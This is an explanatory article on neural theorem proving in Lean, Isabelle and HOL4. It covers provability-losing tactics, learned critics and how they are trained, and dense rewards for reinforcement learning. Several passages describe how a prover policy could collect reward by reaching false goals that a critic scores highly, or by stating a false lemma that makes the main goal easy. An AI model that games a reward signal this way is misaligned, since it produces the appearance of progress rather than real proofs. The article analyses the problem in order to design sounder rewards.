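# Unprovable proof goals that learned critics rate as promising

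## How an accepted proof step can leave a goal that cannot be proved

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them. Much recent work on machine-written proofs uses Lean; Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4 are older systems of the same kind. A small component called the kernel checks every finished proof, so it rejects any incorrect proofs a neural network produces. This makes theorem proving attractive for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards.

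Proofs in these systems usually work backwards from the theorem towards known facts. A goal is a list of hypotheses and a conclusion still to prove from them. The manual chapters *Tactic Proofs*, in The Lean Language Reference, and *Proof mode*, in Rocq's manual, describe it in nearly the same terms. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with subgoals whose proofs together prove the original goal. The goals open at any point form the goal state, and the proof is complete when none remain.

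Limperg (2024), in *Aesop*, a set of lecture slides on a Lean search tool of that name, uses a tiny theorem that serves well here. Given that P and R hold, show that P holds and that Q or R holds:

```lean
example (P Q R : Prop) (hP : P) (hR : R) : P ∧ (Q ∨ R) := by
  constructor
  · exact hP
  · right
    exact hR
```

The hypotheses hP and hR stay available throughout. The conclusions still open after each tactic, written after the symbol ⊢, are these:

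| Tactic | Conclusions still open |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ P ∧ (Q ∨ R) |
| `constructor` | ⊢ P and ⊢ Q ∨ R |
| `exact hP` | ⊢ Q ∨ R |
| `right` | ⊢ R |
| `exact hR` | none |

If the proof uses `left` instead of `right`, Lean accepts the tactic and shows a new goal, ⊢ Q, with P and R as hypotheses. These hypotheses don't imply Q, so the goal can't be proved. The theorem is still true, and going back and using `right` would finish the proof in two steps. The new goal also looks like progress because its conclusion is shorter, Q instead of "Q or R".

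### The guarantee runs one way

Lean raises no error because `left` did everything a tactic has to do. The Lean Language Reference explains that tactics build a proof term, an expression that the kernel can check, and that each open goal is an unfinished part of it. `left` supplies the term for "this disjunction holds by its left side" and leaves a hole where a proof of Q belongs. The expression is well formed so far. To reject the step, Lean would have to establish that nothing can fill the hole, which for arbitrary goals is as hard as theorem proving itself. The kernel will not certify a proof with a hole in it, so no false theorem gets through, but any work spent on an unprovable goal is wasted.

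The property that `left` does have is what Limperg and From (2023), in *Aesop*, the paper on the search tool, call provability-reflecting. If a tactic turns goal G into subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ, then

- provability-reflecting means: if G₁, …, Gₙ are all provable, G is provable;
- provability-preserving means: if G is provable, G₁, …, Gₙ are all provable.

Every tactic should reflect provability, meaning that if all its subgoals are provable, so is the original goal. This requirement goes back to LCF, an ancestor of today's proof assistants. *Natural Deduction as Higher-Order Resolution* explains that an LCF tactic returned its subgoals along with a "validation" function, which rebuilt a proof of the goal from proofs of the subgoals. Only some tactics also preserve provability, meaning that they turn a provable goal into subgoals that are all provable. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues,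 2025) states the two properties as inference rules in opposite directions and requires preservation only of "safe" tactics. `constructor`, applied to an "and", is safe because anyone who can prove P ∧ S can prove both P and S. `left` is unsafe because it replaces P ∨ S with P, which may be unprovable even when S is provable. When an unsafe tactic takes a provable goal to subgoals of which at least one is unprovable, it has made a provability-losing step. Picking the wrong side of a disjunction is the simplest of many such steps.

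The guarantee also runs only from the subgoals to the theorem, so an unprovable subgoal does not show that the theorem is unprovable. If ⊢ Q has no proof, `left` was the wrong choice, but the theorem can still be proved another way. Any training penalty should therefore apply to the tactic, because a prover that gave up on the theorem would miss a proof that exists.

### A goal as a closed statement

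To say that a goal is false, one has to read it as a complete statement. Collect its variables as x, its hypotheses as H and its conclusion as C. The goal then amounts to

∀x (H(x) → C(x)),

"for all x, H(x) implies C(x)". Liu and colleagues define the proposition behind a goal in this way. Its negation is

∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)),

and a counterexample is any concrete value of x that makes the negation true: it satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion. A goal with a counterexample is a false goal. For the goal that `left` produced, the variables are P, Q and R themselves, and the counterexample is P true, Q false, R true.

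A counterexample must satisfy a goal's hypotheses and violate its conclusion. For example, if a goal about a natural number n has the hypothesis n ≥ 2 and the conclusion n² > 4, then n = 2 is a counterexample, since 4 > 4 is false. The value n = 1 also violates the conclusion, but it is not a counterexample because it violates the hypothesis. If the hypotheses contradict each other, no value satisfies them all, so the goal is true whatever its conclusion is, even 0 = 1. Proofs by contradiction often pass through such goals, so a model that learned to give low scores to absurd-looking conclusions would underrate many sound proofs.

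Some proof steps leave goals that contain a metavariable, a placeholder for a term to be chosen later. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. Neither goal is true or false until ?m is chosen. Choosing 3 makes both true, while choosing 7 makes the first goal true but turns the second into 7 ≤ 5, which is false. Until the choice is made, the two goals should be tested together, as the single statement "there is an m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5".

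### False, stuck and independent goals

A proof search can fail on three kinds of goal, and the failure alone doesn't show which kind it was. If the goal is false, no proof exists (assuming Lean's logic is consistent) and further effort is pointless. A stuck goal is true, but the prover cannot prove it by its present route or within its budget; a missing lemma or a longer run might be enough. Limperg and From describe how a prover's own choice of steps can leave it with stuck goals. Suppose its only useful rule proves P ∧ Q in one step. If the prover always splits an "and" before trying anything else, it never applies that rule, and the search stops at P and Q, which are both true but which it has no rule to prove. The rarest kind is a goal independent of the axioms, for which neither the statement nor its negation has a proof, as with the continuum hypothesis in standard set theory.

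Search programs label failed goals, but the labels record only what a particular rule set or model managed to do. Aesop marks a goal "stuck" once it has tried every applicable rule and every resulting branch has failed too. This can happen to a true goal as readily as to a false one, so Aesop uses "stuck" more broadly than the sense just given. The prover in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) marks a goal "invalid" when Lean has rejected every tactic the model sampled for it, or when those tactics led only to other invalid goals. If the budget runs out before anyone proves or refutes a goal, it is best described as unresolved.

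Penalising steps that lead to false goals teaches the model to avoid dead ends, but penalising steps that lead to stuck goals also teaches it to avoid hard mathematics, including the proof routes it most needs to learn.

### Policy, critic and dense reward

Step-by-step learned provers have a prover policy, which proposes tactics, and a critic, which scores how promising a goal state is so that the search can spend its budget on the better branches. Both are often part of a single network. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) observes that many components of current provers are effectively such scorers, estimating whether a move is likely to lead to a proof within the remaining budget.

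The critic's score means different things in different provers. Lample and colleagues treat it as the probability that the prover can solve the goal. In *NanoProof*, a small open prover for Lean 4 (Kripner and Straka, 2026), the critic predicts the negative depth of the remaining proof, so a goal three levels from completion should score about −3. A false goal has no proof, so it has no correct score on this scale, but the network still outputs a number.

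Learned critics do help provers find proofs. Gauthier (2021), in *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, added a learned estimate of provability to TacticToe, a prover for HOL4, and ran it for 30 seconds on each of 15,948 library theorems. TacticToe proved 8,913 of them, compared with 8,812 when a constant replaced the estimate. The gain is small, though it came from a very small network.

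In all of this the critic only steers the search. Its score is also a tempting reward for training the policy, because the natural reward is 1 for a finished proof and 0 for everything else. *Constructing a Neuro-Symbolic Mathematician from First Principles* (2026) calls credit for intermediate steps "intractable" under such a reward. GRPO, a popular training method, samples a group of attempts at one theorem and scores each against the group's average. If every attempt fails, as usually happens on hard theorems, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. A dense reward, given at intermediate steps as well as at the end, provides a training signal even when no attempt finishes the proof.

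Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tried a dense reward based on whether Lean accepts each tactic, with no learned critic. In a failed proof, an accepted tactic scores −0.05, while the first error and everything after it score −0.1; in a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one model from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems, where GRPO with the outcome alone gained about half as much. On the harder ProofNet benchmark, the same model stayed level with the same number of attempts (19.1% before, 19.0% after). Denser feedback can therefore help, though somewhat unevenly. But Lean's acceptance of a tactic doesn't show whether the resulting goal can be proved. In a failed attempt, `left` and `right` both score −0.05, even when one of them leaves a goal that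 cannot be proved, while a typing mistake scores −0.1.

A learned critic could in principle distinguish provable goals from unprovable ones, which makes it appealing as a reward. This fails when the critic gives a false goal a high score, such as 0.8 for ⊢ Q.

During search, an unprovable goal wastes budget. Lample and colleagues value a goal by multiplying the values of the subgoals under a tactic, with 1 for a solved subgoal and the critic's score for an open one. The subgoal ⊢ P is solved, so the branch through `left` gets a value of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, although its true value is 0, and the search keeps returning to it. Lean will accept further tactics there, such as one that assumes "not Q" and asks for a contradiction. Each adds new goals to explore, so the branch may never be labelled "invalid". Lample and colleagues note that such unprovable subgoals are frequent and consume significant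 budget. They contrast this with chess, where a weak move need not lose the game and exploring it can still be informative.

In training, the policy itself learns to take the losing step, `left`. Suppose the designer rewards each tactic by the rise in the critic's score, and the critic scores ⊢ Q ∨ R at 0.5, ⊢ Q at 0.8 and ⊢ R at 0.75. Then the reward is 0.3 for `left` and 0.25 for `right`. On this toy theorem, the reward of 1 for a finished proof would soon outweigh that difference. On a theorem that the prover finishes once in a thousand attempts, the final reward averages only about 0.001 per attempt, so the policy learns the step that the critic scores higher.

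There is a standard defence of such payments. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) restates a general theorem about sparse rewards: adding

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score of states and γ the discount factor, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over an attempt of T steps these payments add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), since everything in between cancels. The protection thus depends on the last term. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an attempt ends, the policy eventually gives back whatever it collected for reaching the false goal. If the attempt simply times out on a goal scored 0.8 and nobody resets the score, the policy keeps the money.

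Even with the reset, the deduction has to count against the tactic that caused it. Kim and Yun found that crediting tactics with later rewards made training unstable, so they chose to score each tactic on its own. If a learned critic is used in that scheme, the deduction falls on whichever tactic came last, and `left` keeps its 0.3.

Existing systems mostly avoid the problem by not using the critic's score as the policy's reward. Kripner and Straka reward only completed proofs, scoring each by its negative depth, and add only successful proofs to the training data during self-improvement. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, as also favouring short finished proofs. These provers still spend search time on false goals with high scores, but the steps that led to those goals do not enter the training data as successes. Rewarding the policy with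 the critic's score would provide a denser signal but remove this protection.

Either a critic good enough to recognise false goals or a separate check could replace it. A refuter is any tool that tries to show a goal false, whether by testing values, running a decision procedure or proving the negation. If it produces a counterexample, anyone can confirm the result by substituting the values into the goal, whereas a score of 0.8 can't be confirmed this way. If it finds nothing, the goal may be true, or it may have a counterexample that is hard to find. Whoever builds the reward has to choose between trusting the critic to detect false goals and letting a refuter's result override the critic's score.

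## Which proof steps lose provability

Running a refuter on every new goal takes time, and for many tactics that time buys nothing, because no use of them can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Rewriting n + 0 as n is an example. The steps worth testing are those that discard information or leave a conclusion stronger than the original. A small theorem about integers shows many of them:

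x > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > x²

It is true because both numbers are positive and y is the larger.

### Steps that discard information

Lean's `clear` tactic removes a hypothesis. If it removes x > 0, the goal becomes

y > x ⊢ y² > x²

which is false at x = −2, y = 1, since 1 > −2 but 1 is not greater than 4. A prover is unlikely to type `clear` here on purpose, but it can lose the hypothesis in less visible ways. It may state a lemma separately and leave out an assumption, or it may replace a hypothesis with a weaker consequence. Replacing y > x with y ≥ x, for instance, makes the goal false at x = y = 1.

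Limperg and From describe two kinds of Aesop rule that draw a consequence from a hypothesis. A "forward" rule adds the consequence and keeps the hypothesis, which is harmless, while a "destruct" rule replaces the hypothesis with the consequence, which can make the goal unprovable. For example, suppose the goal is to prove B from "A and B", and the rule uses the lemma that "A and B" implies A. A forward rule keeps "A and B", so B can still be proved. A destruct rule leaves only A, and the new goal is false when A is true and B is false.

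Weakening a "for all" hypothesis can also make a provable goal unprovable. Isabelle's *theory Generic*, the source of a manual chapter on its general-purpose proof tools, describes a rule that replaces "P(x) for all x" with the single instance P(t). Suppose the hypothesis is that f(z) > 0 for every integer z, and the conclusion is that f(1) and f(2) are both positive. If the prover replaces the hypothesis with f(1) > 0, the conclusion no longer follows, because a function with f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0 satisfies the new hypothesis but not the conclusion.

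Generalising replaces an expression with a fresh variable. This is often useful, because a proof that (2k)·0 = 0 doesn't depend on the form of 2k, and "m·0 = 0" is easier to read. But when the goal is

⊢ 2k is even

generalising 2k to m leaves "m is even", which is false at m = 1. The evenness came from the expression that the tactic removed. Lean's `generalize` can keep the equation 2k = m as a hypothesis, and with that equation in place the goal stays true.

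The tactic `exfalso` discards the conclusion and puts False, the proposition that never holds, in its place. The step is sound, since anything follows from a contradiction. On the theorem about squares it leaves

x > 0, y > x ⊢ False

and x = 1, y = 2 is a counterexample. Any values that satisfy the hypotheses would do, because no values can make False true. This makes a losing `exfalso` one of the easiest losses to detect. The tactic preserves provability only when the hypotheses already contradict each other, as x > 0 and x < 0 do.

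Proof by contradiction leaves a goal that looks almost the same. It also sets the conclusion to False, but it keeps the negation of the old conclusion as a hypothesis:

x > 0, y > x, y² ≤ x² ⊢ False

No integers satisfy all three hypotheses, so this goal is true. The same holds for any true theorem, because values that satisfied both the hypotheses and the negated conclusion would be a counterexample to the theorem. A critic that judged goals only by their conclusions would give this goal and the `exfalso` goal the same score, although this goal is true and the `exfalso` goal is false.

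### Steps that leave too strong a conclusion

To prove y² > x² by transitivity, a prover picks a number in between and proves two inequalities. If it picks y, the two goals are

x > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > y

x > 0, y > x ⊢ y > x²

The inequality y² > y is true, since y is at least 2. The inequality y > x² is false at x = 2, y = 3, because 3 is not greater than 4. It holds whenever x = 1, so testing only that value of x would miss the problem. Picking xy as the middle term gives y² > xy and xy > x², which are both true. Whether the tactic preserves provability therefore depends on the middle term that the prover supplies.

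Applying a lemma of the form "P implies Q" to the goal Q leaves P, which may be a stronger statement. The example in the Aesop documentation that Limperg maintains is a lemma about lists: if xs is non-empty, so is xs ++ ys, the list xs followed by ys. Applied to

ys is non-empty ⊢ xs ++ ys is non-empty

it leaves "xs is non-empty", which is false when xs is the empty list and ys is [1].

Congruence makes the corresponding move for equations. To prove f(a) = f(b), it is enough to prove a = b. On the goal

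⊢ x·0 = y·0

this leaves x = y, which is false at x = 1, y = 2, although both sides of the original equation are 0. On x + 3 = y + 3 the same tactic loses nothing, because anyone who knows that x + 3 equals y + 3 can subtract the 3 again.

Choosing one side of an "or" is the step from the theorem about P, Q and R, where `left` was a mistake and `right` finished the proof. Sometimes neither side works. Given the goal

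⊢ n is even or n is odd

Applying `left` to the goal "n is even or n is odd" leaves "n is even", which is false at n = 1, and applying `right` leaves "n is odd", which is false at n = 2. Every integer is even or odd, but which one depends on n, and a prover that picks a side at this point picks it for all integers.

A bad witness does similar damage to a "there is" goal. Under the hypotheses x > 0 and y > x, there is an integer z with x < z and z ≤ y, for example z = y. If the prover offers 2x instead, it has to prove

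x > 0, y > x ⊢ x < 2x and 2x ≤ y

This holds at x = 1, y = 2 but fails at x = 2, y = 3, since 4 ≤ 3 is false.

A false intermediate lemma is the case that should worry the designer of a reward most, because it makes the rest of the proof easier. Lean's `have` states a lemma in the middle of a proof, which creates one goal for the lemma and adds the lemma as a hypothesis to the main goal. If the prover states y > x², the goals are

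x > 0, y > x ⊢ y > x²

x > 0, y > x, y > x² ⊢ y² > x²

The lemma is false at x = 2, y = 3. The main goal is true and now very easy to prove, since y² > y and y > x². In the extreme case, a prover could state False as its lemma, and the main goal would then close immediately. A reward computed on the main goal alone would therefore be highest for the most absurd lemmas. The reward should also count the lemma's own goal, and a single false goal should be enough to reject the whole step. If a critic's scores are averaged, a high score for the main goal can hide the false lemma.

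### Case splits and induction

An exhaustive case split is harmless, though people sometimes list case splits among the risky steps. It makes one copy of the goal for each case and adds that case as a hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis to a true goal leaves it true. Because the cases cover every possibility, proofs of all the copies together prove the original goal.

The confusion probably comes from two neighbouring steps. One is choosing a side of an "or" in the conclusion, as with `left`, whereas a case split on an "or" among the hypotheses keeps both sides, in separate goals. The other is splitting into cases and then dropping the fact that defines each case. Take this way of writing that an absolute value is never negative:

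⊢ (if x < 0 then −x else x) ≥ 0

Splitting on the condition leaves two true goals, −x ≥ 0 with the hypothesis x < 0, and x ≥ 0 with the hypothesis that x is not below 0. Without those hypotheses, the first is false at x = 1 and the second is false at x = −1.

When a prover splits on the value of an expression, it should keep the equation that gives the value in each case. Suppose it splits the even-or-odd goal on whether n mod 2 is 0 or 1. In the 0 case, `left` is now the right move, provided the goal still contains the equation "n mod 2 = 0". If the split dropped the equation, `left` leaves "n is even" with nothing to support it, and n = 1 is a counterexample again. In Lean, a prover can keep the equation by naming it in the call to `cases`.

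A case split can still cause a lot of extra search. In Limperg's example, one hypothesis offers three alternatives and another offers two, so splitting both produces six goals. According to Isabelle's documentation, the rule could even be called unsafe because repeated use can create exponentially many subgoals. This is at most a reason to penalize the extra goals, not to treat the step as a dead end.

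Induction attracts a similar suspicion. Let S(n) be the sum of the first n odd numbers, and suppose the theorem is that S(n) is always a perfect square. Induction leaves the case n = 0 and the step

S(n) is a square ⊢ S(n) + 2n + 1 is a square

The induction hypothesis is too weak to be much use because it doesn't specify which square S(n) is, so a prover may well fail here. But the goal has no counterexample, because S(n) = n² and the conclusion is therefore that (n + 1)² is a square. More generally, if P(n) holds for every n, then P(n + 1) holds under any hypotheses, so induction on a true statement leaves true goals. If the theorem has a proof, so does the step, although finding it may mean proving the theorem some other way. The usual remedy for a stuck goal like this is to prove the stronger statement S(n) = n², whose induction hypothesis is strong enough.

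The goal becomes false only if a later tactic discards the definition of S. Generalising S(n) to a variable s gives

s is a square ⊢ s + 2n + 1 is a square

which is false at s = 1, n = 0, because 2 is not a square. A penalty belongs on the generalisation here. The induction lost nothing, although its weak hypothesis may be what tempted the prover to generalise.

### A first check without testing any values

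Logicians call a rule invertible if it never loses provability. In a sequent calculus, a formal system of proof rules, a goal may have several alternative conclusions. Γ ⊢ A, B means that at least one of A and B holds under the hypotheses Γ.

The calculus shows exactly what `left` throws away. Its rule for "or" replaces Γ ⊢ A ∨ B with Γ ⊢ A, B, keeping both alternatives, and this rule is invertible. A Lean goal has room for only one conclusion, so `left` drops B. Classical logic allows a way round this, which is to keep B among the hypotheses in negated form:

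Γ, not B ⊢ A

Assuming that the right side is false before applying `left` turns the even-or-odd goal into "n is not odd ⊢ n is even", which is true for every integer. Plain `left` leaves "n is even", which is false when n is odd. Proof by contradiction is safe because it assumes the negation of the whole conclusion when it changes the goal to False, whereas `exfalso` changes the goal without adding that assumption.

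Isabelle's classical reasoner, a family of automatic proof methods, sorts its rules into safe and unsafe ones along these lines. A comment by Paulson in the reasoner's source file, *Provers/classical.ML*, gives a test of safety that a person can apply by reading the rule. The premises and conclusion should be logically equivalent, and the premises should contain no variable that is missing from the conclusion. Such a variable would stand for a term that someone still has to choose.

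In classical first-order logic, very few rules can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. The Isabelle manual lists choosing a side of an "or", supplying a witness for "there is", and replacing a "for all" hypothesis with one instance. A variant of the last rule keeps the original hypothesis alongside the instance, so it preserves provability. The manual still classes it as unsafe because a prover can apply it endlessly.

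Aesop's default rules follow much the same division. Limperg and From consider it safe to split an "and" in the conclusion or to split into cases on an "or" among the hypotheses. When an equation gives the value of a variable, Aesop substitutes that value and deletes the equation, which is safe because the variable no longer occurs anywhere in the goal. `left` and `right` are unsafe and start with a success probability of 50%. Using a local hypothesis that has premises is also unsafe, at 75%, because those premises become new goals. The percentages are rough guesses used to order the search, not measured rates of provability.

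For library lemmas, the equivalent check is whether the lemma also holds in the other direction. Suppose the goal is

x ≠ 0 ⊢ x² > 0

When the goal is x² > 0 and x ≠ 0 is a hypothesis, applying the lemma "if x > 0 then x² > 0" leaves x > 0, which is false at x = −1. Applying "x² > 0 if and only if x ≠ 0" leaves x ≠ 0, which is already a hypothesis. Isabelle distinguishes steps that can lose provability from those that preserve it when users register lemmas. It turns an unconditional equivalence into a pair of safe rules and treats a conditional equivalence as unsafe.

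A training pipeline could use these classifications as a list of steps to exempt from refutation, but with some care, because users attach the labels and can get them wrong. Limperg points out that if someone marked the lemma about non-empty lists as safe, Aesop would always try to prove that xs is non-empty and would never try ys.

The labels also record only whether a particular set of rules can prove a goal, and those rules may fail to prove a true one. On the Lean community's chat forum, Gadgil and Limperg (2023) discuss a goal of the form "A and B" for which Aesop's safe split caused the next step to fail. Gadgil said this was not an error in Aesop. The split cannot have made a true goal false, but it left the prover stuck. Aesop's simplification phase can cause the same problem. If it rewrites `[x] ++ xs` to the equal list `x :: xs`, the rules about `++` no longer apply. A reward meant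 to track falsity should therefore depend on whether the new goal is logically equivalent to the old one, not on whether the prover's other rules fit it.

An unsafe label means only that some uses of a rule lose provability. In the theorem about P, Q and R, `right` was an unsafe step, but it was also the step that proved the theorem. Penalising every unsafe step would penalise the prover for choosing witnesses, which it must do to prove a "there is" statement unless it argues by contradiction or uses an existing result. The distinction between safe and unsafe is also vague, according to Isabelle's documentation. It is best used here to decide which steps can skip a refuter, because an unsafe label alone is no evidence that a step lost provability.

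### Goals that share a metavariable

The goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 have a common solution. Transitivity can also leave goals that are each easy alone and impossible together. Over the natural numbers, take the true goal

k = n + 1 ⊢ n < k

Applying transitivity to n < n + 1 with an undecided middle term ?m leaves two goals, n < ?m and ?m < n + 1. Choosing ?m = n + 1 proves the first, and choosing ?m = n proves the second, but no single choice proves both because no whole number lies strictly between n and n + 1. The transitivity step therefore loses provability before ?m is given a value. A critic that scored the goals one at a time would score both as easy.

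Together, the two goals mean that for all n and k with k = n + 1, there is an m such that n < m and m < k. The "there is" comes after the "for all" because the prover may choose a term for m that mentions n and k. The "there is" also makes a refutation harder to confirm than for an ordinary goal, since substituting numbers for n and k isn't enough. Confirming that n = 0, k = 1 is a counterexample also requires a proof that no whole number m lies between 0 and 1.

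A refuter can also make the opposite error by treating ?m as an ordinary variable. It would then report 2 ≤ ?m as false at ?m = 1 and penalise a good application of transitivity. The proof needs only one value of ?m that satisfies both 2 ≤ ?m and the other goals.

*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Lean prover built on a graph neural network, gives an example with three open goals: supply a natural number ?x, prove that ?x is odd, and prove that ?x is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The prover can easily close the first goal with any number, but the other two might then be impossible to prove. If it picks 3, for instance, it can't prove that ?x is perfect, and if it picks 6, it can't prove that ?x is odd. Whether an odd perfect number exists is an unsolved problem, so although each goal looks easy on its own, nobody knows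 whether any choice of ?x leaves both remaining goals provable.

In such cases the losing step may be one that closes a goal. Suppose the hypotheses are n < a, n < b and a < k, and the prover is again working on n < ?m and ?m < k. Taking ?m = a would finish the proof. If the prover instead closes n < ?m with the hypothesis n < b, Lean sets ?m to b everywhere, and the remaining goal becomes

n < a, n < b, a < k ⊢ b < k

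which is false at n = 0, a = 1, b = 5, k = 2. The number of open goals fell from two to one, and the damage is in the goal that the tactic didn't work on. A reward for closing goals would pay for this step.

Isabelle and Aesop both guard against steps that can make other subgoals unprovable by fixing a placeholder they share. Isabelle treats even proof by assumption, normally the most harmless step, as unsafe when it fixes such a placeholder. In Aesop, a safe rule that assigns a metavariable loses its safe status for that step and, as Limperg explains, gets a success probability of 90%. Aesop also records b < k as an additional subgoal of the step that chose b. A reward could use the same bookkeeping, because it attaches the false goal to the tactic responsible for it.

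Kripner and colleagues' LeanTree already does this grouping. It detects which goals share metavariables, keeps those goals together in one search node, and separates them once an assignment makes them independent. The order in which a prover works on the goals also matters. Aniva and colleagues observe that a prover facing ?x and ?x ≥ 2 can prove the inequality first, using the fact that every number is at least itself, which sets ?x to 2. Their prover also has a tactic, `inhabit`, that fills a goal with a default value, which is 0 for natural numbers in Lean. Using it on ?x first would leave the unprovable goal 0 ≥ 2.

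### How often accepted tactics lose provability

*Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks* (Sadi, 2026), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, reports that 75–83% of the syntactically valid tactics from three neural provers are "logically incorrect". If this meant that the tactics were accepted but led to unprovable goals, most of these provers' syntactically valid tactics would be dead ends.

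It measures something else. Sadi ran the provers on 1,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library and sorted each tactic by whether Lean could parse it and whether it then advanced the proof state. The error rate is the share of parsed tactics that did not advance it:

| Prover | Tactics generated | Parsed | Advanced the state | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65,999 | 56,254 | 9,661 | 82.8% |
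| ReProver | 774,495 | 416,041 | 100,884 | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5-RL | 174,274 | 142,696 | 24,807 | 82.6% |

The "logically incorrect" tactics are mainly ones that Lean parsed but then rejected, such as an algebra tactic applied to the wrong kind of goal. A `left` that leaves a false goal still advances the state, so Sadi counts it as valid. The steps that lose provability are therefore among the 17–24% that Lean accepted, but the thesis doesn't report them separately.

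Its other numbers don't show how many steps lose provability either. InternLM2.5-StepProver proved 457 theorems with proofs that averaged 1.63 tactics, which comes to about 745 tactics, or roughly 8% of the 9,661 that advanced the state. The remaining 92% will include steps that lost provability, but also steps towards true goals that the prover couldn't finish in its 180 seconds, and sound alternatives that it no longer needed once it had found a proof.

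A direct measurement would start from goals known to be provable, for example those that occur in finished library proofs. The prover would propose tactics for them, Lean would discard the ones it rejects, and a refuter would examine the goals left by the rest. The share of accepted tactics that leave a refuted goal would be a lower bound on the loss rate, because a refuter can miss counterexamples. It would also be worth reporting separately for each kind of tactic, since the risk differs so much between them:

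| Tactic or step | Risk | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" | None, apart from any side conditions | Confirm that the lemma runs both ways; test its side conditions |
| Removing or weakening a hypothesis | False goal if the proof needed the lost fact | Look for values that violate the lost fact and the conclusion |
| `exfalso` | False goal unless the hypotheses contradict each other | Find any values that satisfy the hypotheses |
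| Proof by contradiction | None | Confirm that the negated conclusion is a hypothesis |
| `generalize` | False goal if the expression's form mattered | See whether the equation was kept; if not, try values of the new variable |
| `left` or `right` | False goal if the other side was needed for some values | Test the chosen side on several values |
| Transitivity through a chosen term | One of the two inequalities may be false | Test both, on more than the smallest values |
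| Applying a one-way lemma, or congruence | The premise may be stronger than the goal | See whether the converse holds; if not, test the premise |
| `have` with a new lemma | False lemma, easier main goal | Test the lemma itself |
| Witness for "there is" | False goal if the witness fails for some values | Substitute the witness and test |
| Exhaustive case split | None if each case keeps its defining fact | Look for that fact among the hypotheses |
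| Induction | Usually a stuck goal | Check that no hypothesis or definition was lost |
| Any step that assigns a shared metavariable | A different open goal may become false | Test the goals that shared it, after the assignment |

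## What a critic's training labels say about false goals

A critic's score for the goal left by a losing step depends largely on its training examples. Each example pairs a state with a label, such as "two steps left" or "not proved". Some labelling methods leave out false goals altogether, while others include many but give them the same label as true goals that the prover failed to prove.

### Steps remaining in a finished proof

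*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to predict how many steps remain in a Lean proof. It runs the neural prover ReProver on a large set of theorems, keeps the shortest proof found for each, and labels every state in that proof with its distance from the end. In the theorem about P, Q and R, ⊢ Q ∨ R is two steps from the end and ⊢ R is one. The false goal ⊢ Q, which `left` produces, gets no label, and neither does any other false goal, because no finished proof passes through one.

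Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual number of steps, so it does not constrain predictions for goals outside the data. A network that predicts 1 for ⊢ Q fits the data as well as one that predicts 500. The network extrapolates its prediction for ⊢ Q from provable states. One of the closest is ⊢ R, which has the same hypotheses, an equally short conclusion and the label 1. A low prediction for ⊢ Q is therefore plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because George and colleagues measured accuracy only on states from finished proofs. On 8,820 such states, all from theorems kept out of training, the predictions were off by 3.15 steps on average.

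That figure is for a model that reads the earlier tactics as well as the current state. Without the earlier tactics, the average error was 5.08 steps. The history could in principle expose a losing step, since it would include the word `left`. But the histories in the training data come from finished proofs, so none of them contains a losing step. Most of the proofs were very short, so George and colleagues rebalanced the data by keeping only 1% of the examples from proofs of one to five steps and all of those from proofs longer than 20. This changed the mix of provable states but added no false ones.

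Combining the predictions with ReProver's own ranking of tactics reportedly improved proof search by 3.8% over a baseline of 41.4% on theorems from Lean's library. A search visits many states that aren't part of any finished proof, so the predictions extrapolated to those states are presumably better than noise. The improvement doesn't show whether false goals received worse predictions than true ones. George and colleagues mention using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning only as a future possibility.

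### Proved and unproved goals in a search

A designer can get negative examples from the goals that a search visited but failed to prove. Gauthier did this for HOL4 in 2021, because the human-written proofs in its library contain no negative examples. Whenever a TacticToe search proved its theorem, Gauthier labelled the proved goals in the search tree positive and all the others negative. This gave 34,021 positive and 154,388 negative examples.

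The negative label covers both false goals and true goals that the search left unproved. Suppose the search is working on ⊢ Q ∨ R, with R among the hypotheses. It tries `left` and gets ⊢ Q, which is false. It also swaps the two sides and gets ⊢ R ∨ Q, which is true and two steps from a proof. Then it tries `right`, proves ⊢ R, and stops. Both ⊢ Q and ⊢ R ∨ Q are still unproved, so both become negative examples. Gauthier did not divide the 154,388 negatives into false goals and true ones, so these labels can't be used to measure how much the network learned about falsity.

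The network classified 84.7% of held-out examples correctly, but 81.9% of all the examples are negative. If the held-out tenth has the same mix, always answering "negative" would score 81.9%, and the network makes only about 15% fewer errors than that. It classified 97.5% of its own training examples correctly, so much of what it learned from them did not carry over to new goals.

TacticToe proved 239 theorems only with the estimator and 138 only without it, a small net gain. Some of the 138 losses may come from the time spent running the network, and others from bad scores, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

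Gauthier took training examples only from successful searches, so the 7,136 theorems that TacticToe failed to prove contributed none. A dense reward is most useful on theorems like those, where finished proofs are rare. A critic trained this way would therefore have to score goals that are generally harder than the ones it learned from.

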